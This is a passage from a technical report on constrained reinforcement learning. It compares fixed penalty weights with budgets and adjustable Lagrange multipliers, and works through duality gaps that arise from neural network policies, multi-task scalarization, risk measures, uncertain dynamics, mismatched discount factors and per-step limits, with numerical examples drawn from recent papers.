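McMahan's 2024 paper gives a fast algorithm for problems with one budget. The algorithm returns a policy that stays within the budget and earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. Whether a fast algorithm could get close to the best deterministic policy had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

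The algorithm first reverses the problem and looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required amount of reward. The agent tracks how much reward it still needs. When it acts, it sets a new target for each possible next state, and the immediate reward plus the average of these targets must at least equal the amount it still needs. For example, if it needs 50 and two next states are equally likely, it can set targets of 80 and 20. Tracking these targets lets the algorithm solve the problem backwards from the last step.

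Choosing the targets is itself a knapsack problem, so the algorithm processes the next states one at a time and rounds reward amounts down to a grid. Rounding down makes the targets easier to meet, so it can lower the reward slightly but can't push the cost over the budget.

The running time is proportional to H⁷S⁵Ar³/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and r the largest reward. This is polynomial but far from practical. For Deep Sea Treasure with a limit of 20 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives about 10²⁵, although one can solve the problem by reading a ten-row table. McMahan describes ways to speed up the method, and worst-case formulas often overstate the actual time.

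The resulting policy is deterministic but needs memory, because its action depends on the current target as well as the state. The agent may therefore act differently in the same state on different runs, so an observer needs to see both the state and the target to explain its behaviour.

With two or more budgets, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows the policy to exceed each budget by up to ε. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within every budget. The method tracks the remaining budgets instead of the remaining reward. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of budgets, but the exponents in its running time grow with that number.

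This method also covers limits on the probability that a run exceeds its budget, a case the 2024 paper had called impossible to approximate. That impossibility applies to algorithms that must respect the limit exactly, so the two papers do not conflict.

A designer who can't accept any overrun might run the 2025 method with a slightly smaller budget. On a stepped frontier, this can greatly reduce the reward. If the submarine's limit is 14 steps and the designer enters 13.9 with ε = 0.1, the policy is certain to stay within 14 steps, but the guaranteed reward falls from 50 to 24.

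## Policies represented by neural networks

In Deep Sea Treasure, the frontier dipped because the designer had ruled out random policies. A neural network also limits the choice of policies, because the agent can follow only a policy π_θ that some setting of the network's parameters θ produces. If no θ produces a mixture of two good policies, the frontier can dip between them.

Paternain and colleagues proved that CMDPs have no duality gap when policies are unrestricted, and they argue that the gap remains almost zero when a rich enough network represents the policy. Ramirez and colleagues argue that because deep learning is non-convex, there may be no penalty weight that produces the constrained optimum. The two groups make different assumptions about which policies a network can represent.

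### How much a rich network loses

Paternain and colleagues call a class of networks an *ε-universal parametrization* if, for every policy π, some θ satisfies

∫ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| da ≤ ε in every state s.

The integral is 0 if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 2 if they have no actions in common. With ε = 0.01, the network can approximate any policy with at most half a percent of the probability in each state assigned to different actions.

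Small errors can add up, because a wrong action may lead to a state that the original policy would never visit. The joint distribution of state and action can be off by ε at the first step, 2ε at the second, and so on. Averaged with the discount weights, these errors make the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

For a single budget, a bound on the lost reward takes only a few more lines. Suppose per-step rewards and costs lie between −B and B. Replacing a policy with its closest network then changes the total reward and the total cost by at most

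Δ = Bε/(1 − γ)².

Let π′ be the best unrestricted policy for the smaller budget d − Δ. The network closest to π′ costs at most d and earns at least P(d − Δ) − Δ. The unrestricted frontier is concave, so P(d − Δ) is at least P(d) − λ′Δ, where λ′ is the Lagrange multiplier at the smaller budget. The reward P_θ(d) of the best network within the budget therefore satisfies

P_θ(d) ≥ P(d) − (1 + λ′)Δ.

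Restricting the policies to those the networks can represent can only lower the best penalized value M(λ), so the smallest upper bound for networks lies between P_θ(d) and P(d). The networks' duality gap is therefore also at most (1 + λ′)Δ. This bound is useful only if some policy has a cost below d − Δ.

The published theorem has ε/(1 − γ) where this derivation has ε/(1 − γ)². The published form is correct for the per-step averages (1 − γ)R and (1 − γ)C, but Paternain and colleagues state it for totals, where it can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, with γ = 0.99 and no binding budget. If it never takes that action, it earns a discounted total of 100. If the network can't reduce the probability of that action below 0.5% per step, then ε = 0.01 and the agent earns about 67, a loss of about 33. The published bound would allow a loss of only 1, while the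 corrected bound allows a loss of 100 and so guarantees nothing here. For the corrected bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the total, ε would have to be 0.0001.

The theorem still supports the main claim, since the gap goes to zero as ε does. But it shows only that the values approximately match, not that a fixed weight recovers the optimal policy. It also does not establish whether training finds the best parameters. Paternain and colleagues separately assume that, for every weight, the learning algorithm comes within some δ of the best penalized value. A larger network can reduce ε without reducing δ.

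They tested a poorer representation in their grid world with two bridges by grouping cells together, so that the agent had to behave the same way throughout each group. Larger groups gave a larger duality gap, and with the largest groups the agent never learned a successful policy. This agrees with the theorem, although the policies were lookup tables, not neural networks.

### A problem that every fixed weight gets wrong

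Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a single number x between 0 and π/2. They minimize cos x while keeping sin x within a limit. In terms of reward and cost,

R = 1 − cos x

C = sin x.

Ramirez and colleagues credit the example to two 2021 essays by Degrave and Korshunova, *Why machine learning algorithms are hard to tune and how to fix it* and *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable*. Degrave and Korshunova demonstrated the failure with animations, and Ramirez and colleagues added proofs.

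Reward and cost both rise with x, so the best x is the one whose cost equals the budget d. For d between 0 and 1, this gives x = arcsin d and a reward of 1 − √(1 − d²). With d = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the reward is 0.2.

The penalized objective is 1 − cos x − λ sin x. Its second derivative, cos x + λ sin x, is positive between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the curve bends upwards and its highest point is at one of these ends. The objective is 0 at x = 0 and 1 − λ at x = π/2. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the cost is 1, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the reward is 0. The two ends tie at λ = 1, so no weight gives a value of x in between.

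The frontier's slope at d = 0.6 is 0.75, which would be the right weight if the frontier were concave. But at λ = 0.75, the constrained optimum is the worst choice of x, scoring −0.25 while the ends score 0 and 0.25. Ramirez and colleagues call 0.75 the Lagrange multiplier because the derivative of the penalized objective is zero at the constrained optimum with this weight. The smallest upper bound is 0.6, at λ = 1, so the duality gap is 0.4.

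Adjusting the weight during training doesn't always help. Ramirez and colleagues report that the ordinary primal-dual method either oscillates around the solution or stops at one of the ends. They made it converge by basing the weight on the current excess over the budget as well as the accumulated total. After 1,000 steps, x had reached arcsin d for every budget they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

This change is equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic term can turn the optimum into a peak. With a quadratic coefficient β of 10 and λ = 0.75, the augmented objective is 0.17 at the optimum, 0 at x = 0 and −0.13 at x = π/2. The budget appears in the formula for this objective, as it does for the other objectives that peak at the optimum.

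### What changes if the agent can mix

Suppose the agent may choose x at random. If it takes x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise, its expected cost is 0.6 and its expected reward is also 0.6, three times the reward of the best single x. (In terms of the original loss cos x, the mixture scores 0.4 and the best single x scores 0.8, where lower is better.)

The two ends have the same rewards and costs as the two actions in the two-action problem, and every other x lies below the line between them. Randomization therefore turns the cosine problem into the two-action problem. That problem has no duality gap, but no fixed weight recovers its best policy.

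The example thus has no duality gap if x is an action and the policy can assign any probabilities to the actions, because the zero-duality-gap theorem then applies. It does have a gap if x represents the parameters of the single model that a developer will deploy.

Networks that control robots often fall between these cases. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that a typical network outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. The distribution is usually a bell curve, which has a single peak. The class of such policies is not *closed under mixing*, meaning that it doesn't contain every mixture of its members. For example, an even mixture of a narrow bell curve near x = 0 and another near x = π/2 has two peaks, so it lies outside the class. Averaging the two means gives a single peak halfway between them, not the mixture.

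The mismatch can be large. The single bell curve closest to that mixture covers one peak and misses the other, so the integral in the definition of ε is about 1, and the bound on the duality gap is then too loose to guarantee anything. Adding layers to the network doesn't reduce the mismatch as long as the output is a bell curve.

Widening the distribution recovers part of the lost reward. If x is uniform over the whole interval, the expected cost is 0.637 and the expected reward is 0.363. At the same expected cost, the best single x gives a reward of 0.229, and a mixture of the two ends gives an expected reward of 0.637. A wide distribution with one peak can reach both ends only by also covering the less efficient choices between them.

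A designer can restore mixing by giving the network an extra input, a random number drawn at the start of each run. A large enough network can then learn to follow one policy when the number is low and another when it is high. Networks that choose from a list of actions, as language models do when choosing tokens, can mix two actions in a single state without this input because they output a separate probability for each action.

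### Non-convex losses, dips and poor optimization

Ramirez and colleagues are right that the textbook guarantee for penalties requires convexity and that neural networks lack it. But a loss that is non-convex in the parameters does not by itself create a dip. Suppose a network for the two-action problem has one parameter θ and takes the risky action with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

Reward and cost both equal p, which is neither convex nor concave in θ. The reward–cost points still lie on a straight line, so the frontier has no dip. Its shape depends on which combinations of reward and cost are achievable, not on how the parameters encode them.

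Changing the parameterization can't remove a dip in the frontier either. If we describe the cosine problem by u = sin x instead of x, the cost becomes u, but the achievable points are the same, so the frontier still dips.

Poor optimization can produce similar results for a different reason. Most training methods follow the gradient uphill and can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. In the cosine problem with λ = 0.75, the penalized objective falls until x reaches 0.64 and then rises. The best choice is x = π/2, but gradient ascent from x = 0.5 ends at x = 0. A designer who saw a cost of zero might conclude that the weight was too high, even though starting above x = 0.64 would have given a cost of 1 with the same weight.

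A sweep of weights can jump from low cost to high cost because the frontier has a dip or a straight stretch, or because training failed. A policy found by another method can help identify the cause. Suppose two neighbouring weights give two points on the reward–cost plot, and the other method finds a policy with a cost between theirs. If the new point is above the line joining the two, it scores higher than both at the weight equal to the line's slope, so a finer sweep with a good optimizer would have found a better policy. If the new point is below the line, it doesn't maximize the score at any weight.

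### Twenty weights against twenty step sizes

This comparison helps in judging an experiment in which Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and adjustable weights. They generated 400 points in two dimensions, half from class 0 and half from class 1, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two classes. The constraint required the classifier's predicted probability of class 0 to average at least 70% over all points. An accurate classifier averages about 50%, so the constraint conflicts with accuracy.

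One set of runs used each of 20 values (zero and 19 spread from 0.0001 to 100) as a fixed penalty weight. The other set used each value as the step size for adjusting the weight.

None of the 20 fixed weights produced the target average of 70%. The average was 54% at a weight of 1, lower at all smaller weights, and at least 75% at the six largest. The adjustable weight reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. The five smallest changed the weight too slowly. Its accuracy at the target was 84%. The fixed weight that came closest, 2.15, produced an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%.

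Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid might contain a weight between 1 and 2.15 that reaches the target, and their own results suggest that it would. The adjustable weight settled at 1.83 in 14 of the 15 successful runs and ended at 1.86 in the other. The ordinary primal-dual updates converged without the extra damping that the cosine problem needed, which suggests that the solution is at least a local peak of the penalized objective at that weight. The accuracy figures are further evidence, though only indirect, because training optimized a smoother loss and not accuracy itself. At an average of 70%, the adjustable weight achieved 84% accuracy, compared with about 80% on the straight line between the two neighbouring fixed-weight results.

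The experiment shows that step sizes are easier to choose than penalty weights, but it does not rule out a fixed weight that would have worked. A designer could have searched for one between 1 and 2.15 with a few more runs. The classifier was also a linear model with three parameters, not a neural network.

Ramirez and colleagues did use a neural network in their experiment on sparsity, where the search for a weight took seven runs. The network classified handwritten digits, and the limit was that it could use at most half of its connections. Sorted by weight, the seven results were:

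| Penalty weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 0.221 | 50.5% |
| 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 25.3% |

The share of connections falls gradually, without the jump between extremes seen in the cosine problem, so a non-convex network can respond smoothly to a penalty. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, so the task is little guide to how much a badly chosen weight can reduce performance. If the limit came from a device's memory, mixing would not have been an acceptable substitute, because each network would have to fit in memory, even if their average size was within the limit.

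The remaining argument for the adjustable weight is that it requires fewer training runs. In timings by Ramirez and colleagues, it lengthened a run by 1.6% on the sparsity task and about 5% on the classification task, which is less time than one extra run with a different fixed weight would take.

### Networks that share capacity between tasks

The trade-off front dips for some neural networks. In *multi-task learning*, a developer trains one network to do several tasks, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of their losses. This sum has the same form as a fixed penalty, with one task's loss as the objective and the others as costs. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warned that such sums miss the parts of the front that dip.

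Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when tasks compete in linear networks with one hidden layer shared by all the tasks and a separate output for each. The tasks compete if the layer has fewer units than there are tasks. If it has at least as many, the network can do every task as well as any linear model can, and any positive weights on the task losses give the best result.

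For a layer with a single unit, Hu and colleagues showed that weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some of the tasks' best linear predictions can be reversed so that no two predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. They prove a similar result for layers with one unit fewer than the number of tasks, but not for the sizes in between.

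The problem arises, for example, with three tasks whose best predictions each have a correlation of −0.2 with the other two. Reversing the sign of one prediction makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative, and no choice of signs makes all three positive. Each task's score is the share of its best prediction that the single unit captures, which is the squared correlation between the two.

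One available network scores 0.36 on each of the three tasks, and no other network does better on one task without doing worse on another. Its scores total 1.08, while networks scoring (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) reach the highest possible total of 1.2, which is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of scores therefore never selects the balanced network.

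Unequal weights don't select the balanced network either. Its weighted average is 0.36 for any weights that add up to 1. The best weighted average is a convex function of the weights and is symmetric in them, so it is smallest when the weights are equal, where it is 0.4. Therefore, for every choice of weights, some other network does better than the balanced one.

With only two tasks, reversing one sign is always enough to meet the condition, so in this model a reward and a single cost of this kind never produce a dip. Hu and colleagues show that, for randomly chosen predictions, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks.

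They also trained networks with one hidden unit to predict three torques in a robotics dataset that fails the condition. With 100,000 random sets of task weights, the results clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks, and a large central part of the front stayed empty. Two specialized methods, which combine the tasks' gradients instead of fixing the task weights, found balanced solutions in that region.

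Hu and colleagues suggest choosing between two trained networks at random. This fills in the dips in the front, and they conclude that weighted sums can then realize every point on it. In this report's terms, that is containment, not recovery. In the example with three tasks, drawing at random from three networks that each neglect a different task gives an average score of 0.4 on every task, which is better than the balanced network. But at equal weights this mixture has the same weighted sum as each of the three networks, so an optimizer may return a network that neglects a task.

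Results for larger networks have been less worrying. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair of target languages, they traced a front by training 54 models, one for each combination of nine fixed weightings and six learning rates. They compared this front with the results of five specialized methods, including one that Hu and colleagues used. On the training data, the results of all five methods lay on the fixed-weight front.

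That is good evidence that developers don't need these methods for translation, but weaker evidence that the front has no dips. Xin and colleagues recorded the weights that four of the methods assigned during training and found that in most runs they barely changed. These methods were in effect using fixed weights, so they were unlikely to reach a point that fixed weights miss. Hu and colleagues make the related criticism that the theory Xin and colleagues cite in favour of weighted sums assumes convex losses and so cannot explain results for neural networks.

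Xin and colleagues used a small model, with 120 million parameters, to make the languages compete. Making the model deeper moved the whole front outwards, improving both translations at once. For French and Romanian, there was a clear trade-off on the training data, but on test data one weighting was best for both languages. A penalty weight or budget chosen from the trade-off on training data could therefore be wrong for new data.

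### Weight sweeps on simulated robots

Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). They used eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection. In four of them a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot has a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run.

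The smoothed curves of average reward against average cost differ between robots. For a robot that moves in circles, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. For a robot that presses buttons, it is roughly straight. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again.

The first two shapes are compatible with a concave frontier, though the nearly straight one would make budgets hard to hit with a fixed weight. The Hopper curve gets steeper again. A frontier with that shape has a dip, which a sweep of fixed weights can't trace, so the curve's shape must come at least partly from training that missed the maximum, from the smoothing, or from the way the weight entered the training. Spoor and colleagues suspect that the smoothing, combined with large differences between seeds, caused another irregularity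 in the Hopper results.

The weight was not strictly fixed, either. At each update, their method rescaled the gradient of the cost to the same length as the gradient of the reward and then multiplied it by λ. The effective weight was therefore

λ × (length of the reward gradient) / (length of the cost gradient),

which changes as the policy improves. If the gradients were exact and the rescaling immediate, the cost term would always be λ times as long as the reward term. For λ below 1, every small step would then increase the reward, whatever the cost, and for λ above 1 every small step would reduce the cost. Budgets in the middle would be reachable only at λ = 1.

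The actual runs were less extreme, presumably because the gradients were noisy estimates and the method averaged the scaling factor over time. On the button task, for example, Spoor and colleagues selected a weight of 4.33 for a cost limit of 25 and 7.95 for a limit of 10. But the curves do not show what a fixed reward of r − λc would produce.

The spread between seeds may be more informative than the curves. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the selected fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Costs can't be negative, so a few runs must have had very high costs while most were well below the average. An adjustable weight that responded to both current and accumulated cost above the limit gave an average cost of 387 with a standard deviation of 62. Its average reward was lower, 3,366 compared with 4,089, but its runs stayed much closer to the limit.

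We would expect a fixed weight to behave like this near a critical weight, where policies with very different costs have almost the same penalized value. Unreliable training could have the same effect, and averages over ten seeds cannot separate the two explanations. On a task where the robot must reach a series of goals, neither the two adjustable methods nor the fixed weight kept average cost within the limit of 25. No method was best across all tasks and limits, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing on both steep and flat parts of each curve.

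Repeating one sweep on the circling task with a different learning algorithm, using 15 penalty weights and five seeds, produced a curve with a different shape and a worse trade-off between reward and cost. The task was the same, so at least one of the two curves reflects the limits of its algorithm rather than those of the task.

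## Budgets on rare events, risk and worst cases

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish frequent small costs from a rare large one. Suppose policy A has a reward of 6, with a cost of 10 in 5% of runs and no cost in the rest. Policy B has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 in every run. If a cost of 10 must never occur, the designer should choose B.

Neither a penalty nor a budget on expected cost can select B, because expected cost is the wrong quantity to limit. With a penalty, A scores 6 − 0.5λ and B scores 5 − 2λ, so A scores higher at every λ ≥ 0. A budget also fails, because any budget that allows B also allows A.

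The penalty has to apply to the same quantity as the budget. If the designer subtracts w whenever a run's cost reaches 10, A scores 6 − 0.05w and B scores 5, so any w above 20 selects B.

The problem of ties remains. If a cost of 10 may occur in at most 2% of runs, the best plan is to follow A in 40% of runs and B in the rest, which gives an average reward of 5.4. At w = 20 this plan ties with A and B, and at any other weight one of them scores higher.

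### Limits on the probability of exceeding a cost

When costs build up over many steps, whether a step pushes the total past a limit depends on the earlier steps. The designer can handle this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. If costs are never negative, the agent can then pay a charge of 1 on the step where the total first exceeds the limit. The expected charge is the probability of exceeding the limit, and it is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem. A limit on this probability is therefore an ordinary budget. (For discounted costs, the state can instead hold the remaining allowance, which the agent reduces by each step's cost and then divides by γ.)

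For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions, each with a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 but has a 10% chance of causing a collision. The robot must never have two collisions in one run. The best policy takes the first shortcut, and takes the second only if the first caused no collision, for an expected reward of 1.9. If the designer subtracts w for a second collision, the second shortcut is worth 1 − 0.1w after a first collision, so any w above 10 makes this policy optimal. A robot with no record of what happened at the first junction could take only one of the shortcuts and would earn only 1.

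Control engineers use the same technique for *joint chance constraints*, which limit the probability of leaving a safe region at any time during a run. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a binary variable to the state, which switches to zero when the system first leaves the region and remains zero afterward. With this addition, there is no duality gap, and for each fixed λ some deterministic policy that depends only on the enlarged state is optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) proves that a finite λ attains the tightest bound, but the corresponding optimal policy is mixed, as it can be in finite CMDPs.

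### Variance and the worst outcomes

Two other common measures of risk are the *variance*, the average squared distance of a run's cost from its mean, and the *conditional value at risk*, the mean cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. For A, half of the worst 10% of runs cost 10 and the other half cost nothing, so their mean cost is 5.

| Quantity limited | Policy A | Policy B | Linear in the occupancy measure? |
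|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 2 | yes |
| Probability that cost reaches 10 | 0.05 | 0 | yes, if the state records accumulated cost |
| Variance of cost | 4.75 | 0 | no |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 5 | 2 | no |

A large enough penalty on either variance or the mean cost of the worst 10% of runs selects B. If the penalty instead uses the worst 30% of runs, A's mean cost over those runs is only 1.67, and A again scores better than B at every weight. A variance penalty also misses costs that are the same on every run, so a policy that always has a cost of 100 receives no penalty.

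To see why neither measure is linear, write Z for the total cost of one run. Then

variance = the minimum over m of E[(Z − m)²]

mean of the worst share q = the minimum over t of t + E[max(0, Z − t)]/q.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published the second formula in 2000. For a fixed m or t, each expectation is linear in the occupancy measure, provided the state records accumulated cost. But the best m or t depends on the policy, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. The risk of a mixture of two policies is therefore at least the average of their risks, and can be higher, while its reward is exactly the average of their rewards. So the frontier can dip even when policies may randomize.

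Suppose the robot follows A in a fraction a of runs and B in the rest. Its reward is then 5 + a and its variance is 7a − 2.25a². With a variance limit of 2.44, the best choice is a = 0.4, for a reward of 5.4. The penalized objective 5 + a − λ(7a − 2.25a²) curves upwards in a, so its maximum is always at a = 0 or a = 1. The smallest upper bound is 5.51, at λ ≈ 0.21, which leaves a duality gap of 0.11.

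For the worst 10% of runs, a limit of 4 allows a = 0.5 and a reward of 5.5. The smallest penalized bound is 5.67, so the values do not match. Containment also fails, because the best mixture scores lower than A and B at the weight where A and B tie.

The designer can close the gap by fixing t. With t = 2, the limit of 4 becomes a limit of 0.2 on the expected excess of cost over 2. This excess is an ordinary expected cost, equal to 0.4 for A and 0 for B. At a weight of 2.5 per unit of excess, the bound is exactly 5.5 and the even mixture is one of the maximizers, but it still ties with A and B, so recovery fails. The designer also has to know the best t, which generally depends on the budget. Fixing m closes the gap for variance in the same way.

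### When the dynamics are uncertain

A designer who does not know the transition probabilities exactly may want the budget to hold for every plausible set of them. In a *robust* constrained problem, R is a policy's lowest expected reward across these sets and C is its highest expected cost. The set that gives the lowest reward may differ from the one that gives the highest cost.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example with a duality gap. We can think of the states as a machine working and the same machine under maintenance. The machine earns 1 for each working step. At each such step we can request maintenance, which begins at the next step with an unknown probability u between 0.25 and 0.75. Maintenance lasts one step. The discount factor is ½, so the discounted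 number of steps in a run is 2.

Suppose the machine must spend at least 1/9 of a discounted step under maintenance, whatever u is. This is the same as a budget of 17/9 on its discounted working time, so working time is both the reward and the cost.

Let x be the probability that the machine requests maintenance at a working step, and T its discounted working time, starting from work. After the first step, it either keeps working, with probability 1 − ux, or returns to work one step later. Hence

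T = 1 + ½(1 − ux)T + ¼uxT, which gives T = 4/(2 + ux).

Working time is lowest when requests succeed often and highest when they succeed rarely. The worst-case reward therefore has u = 0.75 and the worst-case cost has u = 0.25:

R = 16/(8 + 3x)

C = 16/(8 + x).

Eliminating x gives the frontier

P(d) = d/(3 − d), for d between 16/9 and 2.

This curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its ends. With a budget of 17/9, the best policy requests maintenance with probability 8/17 and earns a reward of 1.7. But for any λ, R − λC is largest at one of the ends. Never requesting maintenance scores 2 − 2λ, and always requesting it scores 16/11 − 16λ/9. These are equal at λ = 27/11, which gives the smallest upper bound, 19/11 (about 1.727). The duality gap is 3/110 (about 0.027).

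The published example instead requires a full discounted step of maintenance and reports a gap of 21/22. No policy can meet that requirement, because always requesting maintenance guarantees only 2/9 of a step. The published formula for the best policy would need the probability x to be 8. The theorem is still correct, because the requirement of 1/9 is achievable and produces a gap.

The gap disappears when u is known exactly. Reward and cost are then the same number, so P(d) = d and the frontier is straight. In the next table, the range of u narrows around ½, and the budget is halfway between the costs of always and never requesting maintenance.

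| Range of u | Budget | Best reward | Smallest penalized bound | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.889 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 0.027 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.833 | 1.760 | 1.769 | 0.009 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.803 | 1.796 | 1.797 | 0.001 |
| exactly 0.50 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 0 |

### Why mixing no longer has a memoryless equivalent

When the dynamics are uncertain, the zero-duality-gap proof fails at the step that replaces a random draw between two policies with one memoryless policy. Suppose the machine tosses a fair coin at the start of the run and then either always or never requests maintenance. The memoryless policy with the same working time requests it with probability 2/(4 + u), which is 0.47 if u is 0.25 and 0.42 if u is 0.75, so no single memoryless policy matches the coin toss for both values of u.

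*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle. The penalized objective R − λC is not linear in any one occupancy measure, because reward and cost can have different worst-case dynamics.

A designer can avoid the gap by allowing the coin toss itself as a policy. The toss gives the machine a worst-case cost of 17/9 and a worst-case reward of 19/11, which equals the penalized bound. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that there is no gap if the agent may draw a deterministic policy at the start of each run and Slater's condition holds. They define the value of such a draw as the average of the drawn policies' separate worst cases. As Ma and colleagues reply, allowing these draws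 changes the set of policies, so the theorem and their counterexample are both correct. Recovery fails whether or not the toss is allowed, because at λ = 27/11 the toss ties with always requesting maintenance and with never requesting it.

The designer also can't give the reward r − λc to an algorithm built for uncertain dynamics. The algorithm would use one worst case for the combined reward instead of separate ones for reward and cost. In the machine example, the combined reward is 1 − λ per working step, so the policy switches at λ = 1 instead of 27/11. With λ = 2, the algorithm would always request maintenance, while the policy that maximizes R − λC never requests it.

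Maximizing R − λC directly is also difficult. Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient methods can get stuck at a poor policy, even with the optimal weight and only two possible sets of dynamics. They proposed a method without weights and claimed that it always finds a near-optimal policy, but later withdrew that claim in an erratum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains why by proving that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty about each state–action pair is independent of the others. That independence makes robust problems without budgets tractable.

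Ma and colleagues also avoid weights. Their algorithm reduces cost when the policy exceeds a budget and improves the reward otherwise. It keeps the best policy found within the budgets. In tests on a simulated grid, the algorithm learned a longer route that stayed safe on slippery ground, while a method that did not account for the uncertainty learned a shorter, riskier one. The algorithm's guarantee includes an error term proportional to the amount of uncertainty, which an earlier version of the paper omitted by mistake.

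### Different discount factors for reward and cost

A designer may want to discount rewards and costs at different rates, for instance because money now is worth more than money later but an accident is equally bad whenever it happens. The penalized objective is then no longer the discounted total of a fixed reward r − λc. With discount factors γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost, it is

E[Σ γ_rᵗ (rₜ − λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ cₜ)].

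The effective weight on cost grows or shrinks at every step.

Suppose that at each step an agent can take a risk with reward 1 and cost 1, or do nothing. Let γ_r be 0.9, γ_c be 0.5 and the budget 0.5. Costs are discounted faster than rewards, so the agent should wait before taking risks. If it does nothing for two steps and takes the risk at every step after that, its total discounted cost is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 and its total discounted reward is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

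A memoryless policy takes the risk with the same probability p at every step, so its cost is 2p and its reward is 10p. The budget limits p to 0.25 and the reward to 2.5. The reward and the cost have different discount factors, which define two occupancy measures. The policy that waits takes the risk for a share of 0.81 under the reward's measure and 0.25 under the cost's, and no single p can equal both. With a single discount factor, the two shares would be equal, and some memoryless policy would match both the reward and the cost of the policy that waits.

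In the 1990s, Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz showed that when an objective adds up totals with different discount factors, memoryless policies can fall short of the optimum even in finite problems, and policies that also depend on the time can do better. In the example, adding the step number to the state is enough. Taking the risk at step t is then worth 0.9ᵗ − λ0.5ᵗ, which is positive when 1.8ᵗ exceeds λ. With any λ between 1.8 and 3.24, the agent waits exactly two steps, so a fixed λ recovers the optimum for this budget, although the per-step reward changes with time.

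If the agent can use any policy with memory, the frontier remains concave, because choosing between policies at random at the start of the run averages both totals. The difficulty comes from restricting the agent to memoryless policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Feinberg that, in a problem with m states, it is NP-hard to check whether a memoryless policy can meet 2m − 1 budgets with distinct discount factors. Allowing randomized policies makes the check easy when the budgets share a discount factor, but not when their discount factors are distinct.

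### Limits at every step

A limit on total cost lets the agent incur all of the permitted cost in a single step. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the expected cost at each step. In one example, a controller for a simple moving system is optimal under a limit on the sum of the system's positions, but violates the same limit at step 2 when it applies to each position separately.

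Each step now has its own budget, and therefore its own weight λₜ. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut at each step, with a cost of 1 each time, and the expected cost at each step may be at most 0.3. The shortcut's gain is uniform between 0 and 1 at even steps and between 0 and 2 at odd steps. The robot should take the shortcut when the gain exceeds the step's weight, which is 0.7 at even steps and 1.4 at odd steps. If the designer uses 0.7 throughout, the robot takes the shortcut at 65% of odd steps, while using 1.4 throughout means it never takes the shortcut at even steps.

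If the budget of 0.3 applied to the average over all steps, a single weight of about 0.93 would be enough. The robot would then take the shortcut at 7% of even steps and 53% of odd ones. Its average reward per step would be 0.42 instead of 0.38, but it would exceed the limit at every odd step. If the state shows whether the step is even or odd, the designer can use different weights within an ordinary reward function.

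Li and colleagues prove that a single constant weight gives a value match if every policy that meets the cumulative limit also meets the limit at every step, and if the set of allowed policies has a non-empty relative interior (roughly, it is more than a boundary). The first condition is strong, and the shortcut example does not satisfy it. They suggest satisfying it either by restricting the available policies or by replacing the cost c with max(0, c) and setting the limit at zero. In the second case, costs cannot cancel, so their sum is zero only if each cost is zero.

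Replacing the cost in this way makes the limit stricter, because it forbids any positive cost in any run, not just a positive average. It also sets the budget to zero, and a zero budget may have no finite penalty weight in problems with continuous choices.

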